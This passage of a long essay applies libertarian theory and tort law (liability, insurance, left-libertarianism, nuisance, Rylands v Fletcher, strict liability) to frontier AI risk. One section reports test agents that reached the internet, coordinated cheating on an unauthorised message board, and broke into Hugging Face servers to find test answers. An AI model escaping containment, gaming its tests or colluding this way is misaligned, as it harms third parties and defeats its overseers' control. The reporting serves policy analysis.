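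Soares replies that wanting people to pay for the large costs they impose is consistent with libertarianism, and that many smaller costs aren't worth billing for because doing so would add bureaucracy and discourage useful activity. He doesn't say how large a cost must be before someone should pay for it. A court could at least throw out the hurricane claim, which rests on a mistake about cause and effect, and the danger in the licence case is far above any sensible threshold. Soares doubts that any society could run his scheme, and he wants governments to enforce a worldwide halt to AI development until researchers know what they are doing.

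### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

If nobody pays in advance, the law must rely on the threat of damages afterwards. That threat is weak when the harm could exceed everything the company owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. He will treat the accident as if it cost only $30,000, since that is all he can lose. For the same reason, an electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage and spend too little on making it safe.

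In a simple version of Shavell's model, *x* is the cost of the care a firm takes, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *L* is the loss. The best level of care for everyone together is the one that minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*

A firm whose assets *A* are smaller than *L* will minimise *x* + *p*(*x*) × *A* instead. Suppose the company in the licence case has $100 billion and could halve the risk of extinction, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, by spending $1 billion on safeguards. The safeguards would prevent an expected loss of $41 trillion but would save the company only $50 million in expected damages, so on financial grounds it wouldn't buy them. Its owners would also die in the disaster, which gives them another reason to be careful, but that reason is far too weak to reflect the loss of 8.2 billion lives.

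Such firms also have little reason to insure themselves. If the man with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of his premium would pay for losses he would never have had to bear. A legislature could require him to buy the insurance or to hold more assets. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that these requirements may keep people with little money out of activities they ought to be able to pursue. Compulsory insurance also tends to make people more careful only if the insurer can see how careful they are.

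### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil, the law professor in the AXRP interview, has a way to make developers pay for catastrophes that no court could deal with afterwards. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation, in smaller cases that could have gone much worse. His formula for one victim's share appears in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

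*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

*N* is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate. The first fraction is the victim's loss divided by the total compensable harm expected from the system. The second is how much precautions against her injury would also have reduced the danger of catastrophe, relative to the average for all such injuries.

In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives or pressures people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. Suppose the system also had a 1 in 1 million chance of causing human extinction. If each life is valued at $10 million, *N* is $82 billion. Suppose also that the expected compensable harm is $100 million and one patient has lost $1 million. If her injury is typical, the second fraction is 1, and she receives $820 million in punitive damages in addition to $1 million in compensation.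 Weil wants the jury to use the risk that a reasonable developer would have estimated when it trained and released the system.

An American court could not make this award today. Weil told AXRP that courts can award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and that the Constitution limits how far those damages may exceed compensation. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a similar award in *Foom Liability* ("foom" is slang for an AI rapidly improving itself beyond human control). He would have used a fixed formula to increase the damages for each item the case matched on a list of warning signs. Weil considers that formula arbitrary, though his own would require juries to estimate quantities that experts can't agree on.

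Weil's (2024) best argument for liability is that the government doesn't have to know how to make a model safe. Developers know more than regulators, and the prospect of paying damages gives them a reason to use what they know. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* defends this approach against three other writers who think lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation is in place. Weil also prefers damages to a flat tax on large models. A flat tax suits carbon dioxide because a ton does the same harm whoever emits it, but two models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

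The proposal works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* explains that with 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with 10 they can cover only 10 times that loss. He told AXRP that insurance policies tend to cover at most around $10 billion, though his paper assumed a limit of $1 trillion. To collect $82 trillion in the licence case, courts would need 8,200 near misses at the lower limit or 82 at the higher one. All of them would have to come from a single model, which the company would presumably withdraw after the first. Weil accepts that if near misses are rare, governments may need to approve models in advance, much as they approve drugs. The regulator in the licence case already has that power.

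### Insurers as regulators

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance. The regulator would decide how much cover a model needed, and the developer could release it if an insurer would sell that cover at a price the developer could afford. In the version described in a talk announced by Harvard College (2026), the required cover would rise with how dangerous the model's capabilities could be. This might restrain a developer who thinks the danger is imaginary, because the insurer would lose money if the developer was wrong.

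Insurance can also make people careless, since somebody else pays for their accidents. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers reduce harm anyway. They can inspect a customer's precautions, raise its premium or refuse to cover it, but they have sometimes set prices too low to win business, and some have encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues that insurers can help only where firms already have too little incentive to be careful. He finds many causes of this problem among leading AI developers, including limited assets, a race for customers and overconfident founders. A post from the Institute for Law & AI uses the example of homeowners to explain how insurers can help. Homeowners spend too little on fireproofing because they don't see that it also protects neighbouring houses. An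 insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood gains much more of the total benefit than any one homeowner does.

Trout doesn't expect this to happen without legislation. He would require the few major developers to insure specifically against catastrophes, which he thinks is a better policy than a broad requirement to buy some insurance. He would prefer that they do this through a single specialised insurer that they owned together, and he would forbid a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned.

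His scheme counts an event as a catastrophe if it causes at least $100 million in losses. His examples include a nuclear meltdown and a model that copies itself to other computers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. An insurer would work hard to prevent accidents like these because it would have to pay for them. It would never have to pay for human extinction, so it would reduce that risk only through precautions that also prevent smaller disasters.

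## Left-libertarian claims to the resources AI uses

Left-libertarians think that people who take more than their fair share of the natural world owe something to everybody else. They therefore dispute the second premise of the argument for risky AI, that the developer fully owns its machines. On their view, a developer might owe everyone a payment even if its model were perfectly safe.

In *Why Left-Libertarianism Is Not Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant*, Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka define left-libertarianism by two claims: people fully own themselves, and natural resources belong to everyone in some egalitarian way. They agree with Nozick about people's bodies and labour but deny that the first person to claim a copper deposit becomes its full owner. They don't derive the second claim from the first, because they think people and copper differ so much in moral status that different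 rules should apply to them.

### Four ways to share the natural world

Left-libertarians disagree about what "egalitarian" means here.

| Version | Who may take natural resources? | What does the taker owe? | Can other people refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common use | Anyone may use them, but nobody may own them | Nothing | Only if the use violates their rights over themselves |
| Equal shares (Hillel Steiner) | Anyone | An equal share of the resources' market value to each person | No |
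| Equal opportunity (Michael Otsuka) | Anyone, within a limit | Enough left over for everyone to have an equally good chance in life | Not if the taker stays within the limit |
| Joint ownership | Nobody without collective approval | Whatever the owners agree on | Yes |

On Steiner's version, each person's share is the value of the resources someone claims divided by the number of people. Vallentyne (2013), in *Peter Vallentyne's Reply to Eric Mack*, would set that value by supply and demand, for example by auctioning the resources in their unimproved state. If the land, ore and water used for a data centre would fetch $100 million, an equal share for each of 8.2 billion people would be about 1.2 cents. Otsuka's version could give a disabled person more, because she may need more resources than other people to have an equally good life.

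Neither Steiner nor Otsuka requires the taker to ask permission. *Peter Vallentyne's Response to Jan Narveson* (2013) describes left-libertarians as accepting a "unilateral moral power to appropriate". People often miss this. The Libertarianism.org encyclopedia entry *Left Libertarianism* describes a view on which people need society's permission to use natural resources and must also pay for them. According to Spitz's *Left-Wing Libertarianism*, Nozick feared that any egalitarian condition would make every acquisition depend on unanimous approval. This worry is fair for joint ownership, but a person who owes everyone 1.2 cents doesn't need their consent to take resources.

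### Locke's proviso and the last waterhole

Locke's "enough, and as good" condition is known as the Lockean proviso. Under Nozick's weaker version, nobody may take the only waterhole in a desert and charge whatever he likes for the water. The same limit applies to someone who owns one of several waterholes once the others dry up.

A data centre that drained a desert town's only water supply to cool its chips would break this rule, but a developer that kept a lifesaving model to itself probably wouldn't. Nozick thought a medical researcher who made a new drug from plentiful materials could refuse to sell it cheaply, because other people would be no worse off than if he had never made it.

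The philosopher G. A. Cohen (1986), in *Self-Ownership, World Ownership, and Equality*, argues that Nozick's proviso is too weak. Suppose A and B each grow 10 bushels of wheat on land that anyone may use. A takes all the land, hires B for 11 bushels and keeps 19. Nozick has no objection, because B would have had only 10 bushels if the land had stayed open. But if B is an equally good organiser, he could have taken the land first and kept the 19 himself. If he is a better one, both might have ended up with more. The proviso even lets A keep the 19 bushels when B does all the organising. Cohen thinks this amounts to "first come, first served".

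An AI company could pass Nozick's test by showing that people are no worse off than they would be if the resources it took had stayed open to everyone. Cohen would also ask how well off people would be if a rival or the public had taken the same resources first.

### Which of AI's inputs are natural?

Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka count something as a natural resource only if it has no moral standing and nobody has transformed it. By this definition, much of what a developer pays for isn't a natural resource.

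The land under a data centre is a natural resource, unlike the building, but the land's price partly reflects other people's work. A field next to a power substation, for example, is worth more because of the substation. Henry George, the nineteenth-century American reformer who proposed a single tax on land rents, would have taxed that extra value too, because the landowner did nothing to create it.

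The minerals in a chip start out as natural resources, but most of an advanced chip's price comes from design and manufacturing. The economist Israel Kirzner would exclude even the ore from left-libertarian claims, because he thinks whoever discovers a resource creates it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Libertarianism* rejects his argument without saying why. One reason to reject it is that the ore was there before anyone found it, so the finder can claim credit only for finding it.

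Electricity is a manufactured product, but the sunlight, wind and underground gas used to make it are natural resources. A data centre that runs on gas also releases its exhaust into the atmosphere, and the air belongs to everyone as much as the gas does. River water used for cooling is a natural resource too. Taking it is harmless when the river is full, but not when farmers downstream run short.

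Radio spectrum is perhaps the clearest case, because nobody made the frequencies and too many users on one band interfere with each other. Training a model uses little spectrum, since the chips in a data centre communicate by cable, but phones and drones need it to reach a model remotely. Many governments auction frequencies, much as Vallentyne suggests, although the money goes to the national treasury rather than to everyone on Earth.

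### Who owns the human record?

Training data is the hardest input to classify. Books, photographs and computer code are products of human work, so under this definition they aren't natural resources.

Some writers sympathetic to left-libertarianism define the resources to be shared much more broadly. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs would share out all the external means that help people live as they want, including things people have made. The legal scholar Barbara Fried (2004) reports in *Left-Libertarianism*, a review of left-libertarian writings, that such definitions can include language, art and science. Cohen quotes a bishop in a Willa Cather novel who says of a friend's cooking that there are "nearly one thousand years of history in this soup". A language model depends even more on other people's work, because it learns from the writing of millions of people, many of them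 long dead. No company could have hired enough writers to replace them. However, Cohen warns that people on the left tend to exaggerate how much talented people depend on less productive ones.

The main objection to treating AI training texts as common property is that somebody wrote each of them. If a woman owns her labour and spends a month writing an essay, she seems to have a better claim to it than humanity in general. A left-libertarian who declares the essay common property takes the product of her work without her consent, which self-ownership was supposed to prevent.

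But owning one's labour doesn't settle who may do what with the result. Fried points out that even if Herman Melville owned his mind, his body and the paper on which he wrote *Moby Dick*, that wouldn't settle whether others may publish the novel after two hundred years, write a parody of it or name a rock band after it. It also wouldn't settle whether a company may train a model on it.

The developer's best reply is that training on texts doesn't take them away from anyone. Cohen imagines someone who fences off a common beach, picks up the litter every night and charges a dollar a day for entry, which everyone thinks is worth paying. This satisfies Nozick's proviso even though people used to visit for free. The developer can say that it hasn't even put up a fence, because anyone can still read the texts. This is a good reply to readers, but a weaker one to an illustrator who loses customers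 to a model trained on her drawings.

Perhaps the fairest answer is to treat old works as common property and recent ones as their authors', much as copyright law does by protecting works for a limited time. The developer would owe something either way. It has to negotiate with the writers if they own the record, and if everyone owns it, Steiner's principle suggests that the developer should pay everyone for its value.

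### Fried's charge of incoherence

Fried argues that once left-libertarians start counting what society contributes, they have no obvious place to stop. Van Parijs suggests including a work ethic people learn from their culture, and Steiner includes the genetic information people inherit. If talent and effort are both common resources, self-ownership protects very little.

Each person's share of an AI company's wealth depends heavily on what counts as a common inheritance. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and uses $100 million of natural resources. Each person in the world would get about 1.2 cents if only the natural resources count, but about $122 if the company's entire value does.

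Fried also thinks that many left-libertarian schemes are "morally incoherent" because they forbid the state to take more from people just for being talented, but let it give more to people just for being untalented. She suspects that left-libertarianism is ordinary liberal egalitarianism "in drag".

Vallentyne and colleagues reply that some left-libertarians are "proud, card-carrying liberal egalitarians" and have nothing to hide. Steiner can also explain the payments to untalented people, because he regards their genes as a poor share of a natural resource. Left-libertarians disagree with one another, but so do liberals, and nobody concludes from this that liberalism is incoherent. Fried's rejoinder, *Left-libertarianism, once more* (2005), repeats her two main charges, that self-ownership is indeterminate and that left-libertarianism is a thin disguise for a more familiar view.

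The three philosophers seem to be right that their two principles are consistent. They have more trouble answering Fried's question about where to stop. Their definition of natural resources is fairly clear, but it leaves out books and science, which account for much of a model's value. Van Parijs's definition would let the public claim far more, but it is so broad that it could cover almost anything.

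### AI dividends and public wealth funds

AI companies have made their own proposals for sharing the gains. In October 2025, Anthropic included national wealth funds with stakes in AI in a list of policy ideas. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that could pay its returns to citizens. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested in 2021 that the United States tax large companies and private land and distribute the proceeds to American adults.

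Altman's land tax fits Steiner and George well. His tax on companies and the two wealth funds fit Van Parijs better, because they share out wealth that people have produced as well as the value of natural resources. A tax on compute also fits Van Parijs better, since chips and data centres are mostly products of labour. Alaska's oil fund comes closer to Steiner's idea. It invests part of the state's oil revenue and has paid residents a dividend since 1982.

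None of these schemes is fully left-libertarian, because each pays only the residents or citizens of one place. Left-libertarians usually want to share natural resources among everyone in the world, and Steiner would pay the money into a global fund. The same $1 trillion company that is worth $122 to each person on Earth would be worth about $2,900 to each of 340 million Americans, but an American fund would pay nothing to a miner in Chile who dug the copper.

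Van Parijs also treats a good job as a scarce asset, so he thinks people who have one owe something to people who want one and can't find one. He would tax wages at whatever rate raises the most money and use the revenue to pay everyone a basic income. If AI put millions of people out of work, more people would have this claim, but wages might then be a poor source of revenue.

A dividend gives people a share of the money but no say over what the company does. It could make them less cautious, since anyone who receives part of a company's profits has a reason to want the training to continue. A public fund with a controlling stake could vote to stop the training, but that power would come from its shares, not from anyone's claim to natural resources.

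### Who may refuse?

In the licence case, the company could satisfy Steiner's rule for natural resources by paying everyone their 1.2 cents. It would owe the same amount if it used the data centre to render cartoons, so the payment doesn't depend on the danger, unlike the payments for risk that Soares proposed. Otsuka's rule doesn't forbid the training either, at least as a rule about resources. If the model killed everyone, the land and minerals would still be there, and nobody would have a worse chance in life than anybody else.

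Steiner and Otsuka would have to object on the basis of self-ownership instead. As with Nozick's knife, the company's right to run its chips doesn't include a right to injure people. *Left-Libertarianism* (Vallentyne 2012) also lists prior restraint among an owner's rights, so people may sometimes stop a violation before it happens. But the looser form of self-ownership that Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka prefer clearly rules out only acts that are "highly likely" to cause serious harm, so it doesn't settle whether a company may impose a 1 in 1,000 chance of such harm.

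Joint ownership gives each owner a right to refuse others' use of the property. Cohen compares it to two people who own a house together. Neither may wall off part of it against the other's will, however generous the compensation. In his main example, two people called Able and Infirm jointly own the land and everything else outside themselves. Only Able can work, but he may not farm the land unless Infirm agrees. Infirm can therefore demand part of the harvest, and Able's talent gives him no advantage in the bargaining because each needs the other's cooperation to survive. Cohen assumes that Able can't wait for Infirm to die.

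Able still owns himself, but this does him little good, because everything he might do takes up space or uses some object and so needs Infirm's permission. Cohen provisionally concludes that if joint ownership of the world is real, it determines the whole outcome and other rights become "merely official". He adds that Nozick can't easily object. Nozick considers a worker with no property free even if he must sell his labour every day to survive, and that worker's self-ownership isn't worth much more to him than Able's is to Able.

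If everyone jointly owned the Earth and every decision had to be unanimous, the woman who objects to her 0.1% chance of death could stop the training by herself. She could do so only because everyone would have a veto over everything, so anyone else could also stop the training, for any reason or none, and could stop a bakery from opening or a hospital from treating patients.

Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka mention majority approval as another way to run joint ownership. This would make ordinary life possible again and might justify a licensing regulator who acts for the majority. But the woman would have one vote among billions. A majority that wanted the cures enough to accept the risk could approve the training over her objection, even though her complaint was not about who owned the copper.

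## Nuisance, Rylands v Fletcher and dangerous activities

English and American judges have spent more than four hundred years deciding what owners may do when their activities harm the people around them. They usually did so in lawsuits between neighbours, without a general theory of property. Many began from the Latin maxim *sic utere tuo ut alienum non laedas*, which means that people should use their own property in a way that does not injure other people's.

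The classic example is William Aldred's Case (1610). Thomas Benton had built a pigsty next to Aldred's house, and the stench made the house miserable to live in. Benton argued that people need pigs and that nobody should be too delicate to bear their smell. Aldred won, but the judges said he could not have sued a neighbour who merely blocked his view, because a view is only a pleasure. The maxim therefore can't forbid everything that leaves a neighbour worse off, and an owner has to know which injuries count before he can obey it.

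It may also be unclear which neighbour is injuring the other, as Ronald Coase argued in "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960). He discussed an 1879 case about a London confectioner who had used noisy mortars in his kitchen for more than twenty years. A doctor then built a consulting room against the kitchen wall and complained that he couldn't work. The court ordered the confectioner to stop. Coase pointed out that the noise had troubled nobody until the doctor built there, and that protecting the doctor harmed the confectioner.

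Coase is right that refusing the licence would harm the company. But the doctor could have avoided the conflict by putting his consulting room elsewhere, whereas the woman who objects to her 0.1% chance of death did nothing to create the conflict and can't escape the risk by moving.

### Private and public nuisance

A private nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with somebody's use or enjoyment of land. Judges consider how bad the interference is, how long it lasts and what is normal in the neighbourhood. A data centre could easily be a private nuisance if its cooling fans kept the neighbours awake. The danger from a model is harder to treat as a nuisance, because it doesn't disturb anyone's land until something goes wrong. In England, only people with a right to the affected land can sue. The House of Lords confirmed this in 1997, when residents complained that the Canary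 Wharf tower in London had ruined their television reception.

A public nuisance is an interference with a right that everybody shares, such as the use of a road or a clean river. Public officials normally bring these cases. A private person can sue only if she has suffered a special harm that the rest of the public has not. The woman in the licence case would have difficulty showing this, because her chance of death is the same as everybody else's. An attorney general could sue on behalf of the public, but would still have to persuade a court to act before anyone was hurt.

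England and Wales have also had a statutory offence of public nuisance since 2022, which prosecutors have used mostly against protesters. It covers a person who intentionally or recklessly creates a risk of serious harm to the public, even if no harm follows. A company that trained a model after reading the evaluators' estimate might commit this offence. The statute allows a defence of reasonable excuse, and the company would no doubt cite the cures as its excuse.

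### Stopping a danger before it causes harm

Courts can sometimes forbid an activity before it does any damage. English lawyers call such an order a *quia timet* injunction, from the Latin for "because he fears", and American lawyers speak of anticipatory nuisance.

The traditional English test for an injunction against future harm is strict. In *Fletcher v Bealey* (1885), a paper-maker feared that a heap of chemical waste upstream would poison the river water he used. The judge required proof that the danger was imminent and that the damage would be very serious. He refused the injunction because the leak might be years away and somebody might find a way to prevent it. In *Hooper v Rogers* (1975), a neighbour had cut a track into a slope and put a farmhouse at risk of subsidence. The Court of Appeal was more flexible and said that the test required no fixed degree of probability, but the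 owner of the farmhouse still received money instead of an order to repair the slope.

American courts usually require harm to be close to certain, or at least highly probable, before they will stop an activity. One challenge succeeded in Wilsonville, Illinois, where a company was burying toxic chemicals above an old coal mine with state and federal approval. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court ordered the company to close the site and dig up the waste. Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but thought the required probability should fall as the possible harm grows more severe. His proposal resembles the formula that Nozick considered.

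A 1 in 1,000 chance falls far short of "highly probable", so a court applying the usual American test would probably let the training go ahead. On Ryan's approach, a court could stop it, since no harm could be more severe. In 2008, two men asked a court in Hawaii to halt work on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. They relied mainly on environmental-review law, not nuisance, and an appeal court held in 2010 that a speculative fear did not entitle them to sue. But physicists had studied and dismissed that danger, whereas the evaluators in the licence case take theirs seriously.

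### The rule in Rylands v Fletcher

Other cases concern who pays for an accident when the owner was not careless. John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They failed to seal old mine shafts underneath it, and when the reservoir filled, the water burst through and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands himself had not been careless, but in 1868 the House of Lords made him pay. It approved an earlier judgment that anyone who collects something dangerous on his land must keep it in "at his peril". This is a form of strict liability, a duty to pay for harm even when the owner took all reasonable care.

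A claim under the rule needs four things: an accumulation, a likelihood of mischief, a non-natural use of the land, and an escape.

The rule requires accumulation, meaning that the owner must have brought something onto the land and kept it there for his own purposes. A company brings chips and data into its data centre and makes the model there. The model isn't a physical substance like water, but this may not be a serious obstacle, because courts have accepted that the rule can apply to electricity.

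The rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* applies only if the thing is likely to do damage if it escapes. In *Cambridge Water* (1994), a tannery had spilled small amounts of solvent for years, which seeped into the ground and contaminated a borehole more than a mile away. The House of Lords held that the tannery was not liable because nobody could have foreseen this kind of damage at the time. An AI company that had read the evaluators' report could not use that defence.

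The House of Lords raised the standard again in *Transco v Stockport* (2003), where a leaking pipe had washed away the ground beneath a gas main. Lord Bingham limited the rule to things that pose an exceptionally high danger if they escape, "however unlikely an escape may have been thought to be". This rule suits the woman's complaint better than the test for an injunction, because a low probability of escape doesn't excuse the owner.

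The rule in *Rylands* applies only to a non-natural use of land, a condition Lord Cairns added in 1868. Judges now take this to mean an extraordinary and unusual use. In *Transco*, they held that piping water to a block of flats was too ordinary to qualify, while Lord Goff considered storing large amounts of solvent an almost classic example of non-natural use. Although running a data centre is now fairly ordinary, training a model that competent people think might kill everybody is still unusual.

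The rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* applies only if the dangerous thing escapes from the place the owner controls. Norah Read was inspecting a munitions factory during the Second World War when a shell exploded and injured her. In *Read v Lyons* (1947), the House of Lords rejected her claim because the explosion had not left the factory. An accident that killed a developer's own staff inside the data centre would therefore fall outside the rule.

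### Did OpenAI's agents escape?

The first known case of an AI agent getting out of a developer's computers and damaging someone else's occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they got it and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) called this an "unprecedented cyber incident".

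The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, along with credentials for the company's internal messaging system. They also took over a customer's application on Modal, another cloud service, and used accounts on four other services. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI describes the attack as a "warning shot" and says agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

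OpenAI also let outsiders investigate what had happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and reported the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the third for Redwood Research. Greenblatt (2026) summarises their finding that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

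OpenAI's accounts of the incident mention no lawsuit or demand for compensation, and Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. If Hugging Face sued in England under Rylands, it would have to argue that something had escaped. Something clearly had in the ordinary sense of the word, but the agents' victims received commands and code over the internet, and nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that the model itself left the computers it ran on.

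The Court of Appeal relied on that distinction in *Stannard v Gore* (2012). A fire started at a tyre fitter's premises, spread to about 3,000 stored tyres and destroyed the business next door. The court rejected the neighbour's claim because the fire had escaped but the tyres hadn't. OpenAI could likewise argue that the commands escaped but its model didn't. That argument would fail if a model copied its own weights onto somebody else's computers.

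Hugging Face would have a bigger problem with the rule's land requirement. In *Transco*, the House of Lords treated Rylands as a branch of private nuisance, so it protects only people with rights in land and doesn't cover death or personal injury. Stolen data and compromised servers aren't damage to land. If an agent shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died as a result, the patient's family couldn't claim for the death under Rylands either.

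Australia no longer has a separate Rylands rule. In *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994), a contractor's welding set fire to insulation, and the fire destroyed another company's frozen vegetables. The High Court absorbed Rylands into the ordinary law of negligence, which makes people pay for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. It also held that an owner who allows dangerous work on his premises remains responsible even if he hires a contractor to do it, and that the care required may be so strict that it almost amounts to a guarantee of safety. An Australian victim of an AI agent wouldn't need to prove an escape or own any land, but would have to prove that somebody had been careless.

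### The American tests

Most American courts developed Rylands into a rule about abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, and this rule doesn't depend on neighbouring land. Judges often consult the Restatements, which are summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers. Section 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts lists six factors for judges to weigh, and an activity can qualify without meeting all six.

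| Factor | The company's training run |
|---|---|
| A high degree of risk of some harm | Disputable, since the evaluators expect no disaster in 999 cases out of 1,000 |
| A likelihood that the harm will be great | Clearly met, because the harm would be everyone's death |
| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Met if the 1 in 1,000 remains after the company has taken every reasonable precaution |
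| The activity is not in common usage | Met for now, because few companies can afford to train such a model |
| The activity is inappropriate to its location | Of little help, because no location on Earth would be safe |
| Its dangers outweigh its value to the community | Disputable, because the model might cure diseases |

Under the Third Restatement's shorter test, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and is not in common usage. The activity's location and its value to the community are no longer separate factors. This helps the case for applying strict liability to AI, since a developer can't escape strict liability merely by pointing to the model's benefits.

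Under either test, much depends on whether reasonable care would make the activity safe. In 1990, Judge Richard Posner refused to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for shipping a toxic chemical that leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. He reasoned that careful handling could have prevented the leak and that negligence law could deal with carelessness.

The attack on Hugging Face supports both sides on this question. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that developers can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside a test, and that researchers don't expect better security alone to solve the problem. That suggests some danger remains however careful people are. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs of trouble. One of its teams had noticed agents using the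 message board and reaching the internet in late May. The people who dealt with a related security problem on July 5 didn't understand how serious this was, and the tests resumed. If a more careful company would have stopped the tests, the attack looks like the result of ordinary negligence.

### Is frontier AI development abnormally dangerous?

Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that strict liability suits AI because its creators admit they don't know what good or harm it can do. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* compares advanced AI to handling nuclear waste, which remains hazardous despite every precaution. Gabriel Weil thinks that training and deploying frontier models meet one half of the Third Restatement's test, because they need so much computing power that they are "clearly not activities of common usage".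 He accepts that people will dispute the other half. His scheme for punitive damages would also charge developers for near misses.

*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* makes a narrower proposal to apply strict liability only to systems with unpredictable and uncontrollable properties. If judges were reluctant to do this, state legislatures could tell them to.

One objection is that people had seen dynamite and tigers injure others long before judges made their owners strictly liable, whereas experts still disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. A break-in at a software company in July 2026 weakened this objection, although it was far less serious than human extinction.

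Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, makes a more detailed case against strict liability. He co-wrote RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a primer on how American law might treat developers whose models cause large-scale harm or help other people cause it. That distinction matters because courts have generally refused to impose this kind of strict liability on people who sell dangerous things. A gun shop isn't strictly liable for a murder committed with a gun it sold, because the danger comes from how the buyer uses the gun.

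Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from somebody's cryptocurrency wallet. He thinks it would be absurd to make the developer pay just because its model teaches well. He also expects dangerous abilities to spread to many developers' models, which would make it harder to call them uncommon. And he doubts that courts could clearly define which abilities are abnormally dangerous. A model that can attack a power grid by itself probably counts as abnormally dangerous, but it is unclear whether one that can only find weaknesses in complicated code does.

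Ramakrishnan's broadest objection is that a strictly liable developer pays for all the harm its model does but receives only part of the benefit. If it had to pay every time somebody misused information about medicines, it would make the model refuse too many innocent questions about safe doses. Weil has suggested that governments subsidise beneficial AI instead of relaxing liability. Ramakrishnan replies that even a generously subsidised developer would save money by refusing those questions, so the subsidy would have to reward particular answers to particular people, which no government is likely to manage.

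He also argues that negligence can make developers more careful than strict liability does when a disaster would bankrupt them. In one of his examples, a developer has $5 billion and could cause $200 billion of damage. It can spend $10 million on safeguards that leave a 1% chance of disaster, $50 million on safeguards that leave 0.5%, or $200 million on safeguards that leave 0.1%. Under strict liability it can lose no more than $5 billion, so the three options cost it $60 million, $75 million and $205 million in safeguards and expected losses. It would choose the first, although the third would prevent a further $1.8 billion of expected damage. Under negligence, a developer that paid for the best safeguards might owe nothing after a disaster, so it has a strong reason to buy them.

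Strict liability has an advantage, though, when the question is whether to do something at all. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a longer route to the shops because it is prettier. Each extra mile puts pedestrians in slightly more danger, but hardly any judge would call his choice of route negligent if he drove carefully. Under strict liability he would have to pay for any accident on the way, so he would take the longer route only if the view was worth it to him. Weil thinks negligence has the same weakness with AI, because courts focus on whether a developer took the right precautions and give little attention to whether it should have built the system.

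Weil's side has the better argument about the licence case, at least on how to classify the training. Most of Ramakrishnan's examples concern useful products that somebody else misuses or modifies, but the company in the licence case conducts the dangerous activity itself, so it is more like a blasting company than a gun shop. Its model also wouldn't be any safer if other companies trained similar ones.

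American courts have not settled whether training an AI model is abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan says that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. The first important cases concern chatbots. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss claims against a chatbot's makers in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which settled along with four related cases in January 2026. In another case, the estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleges that OpenAI's chatbot encouraged him and that the company squeezed months of safety testing into a week. These cases concern how chatbots behaved with particular users, so they offer little guidance on whether training itself is abnormally dangerous.

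Existing law also gives developers reason to follow good safety practice. An article in Lawfare notes that courts tend to treat a failure to meet an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. A company that damaged only somebody's finances might still escape liability, because negligence law rarely compensates purely economic losses. Ramakrishnan would allow compensation for such losses when an AI agent does something that would be a crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it. He would also let a jury infer negligence from a serious malfunction alone.

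### Paying for danger and forbidding it

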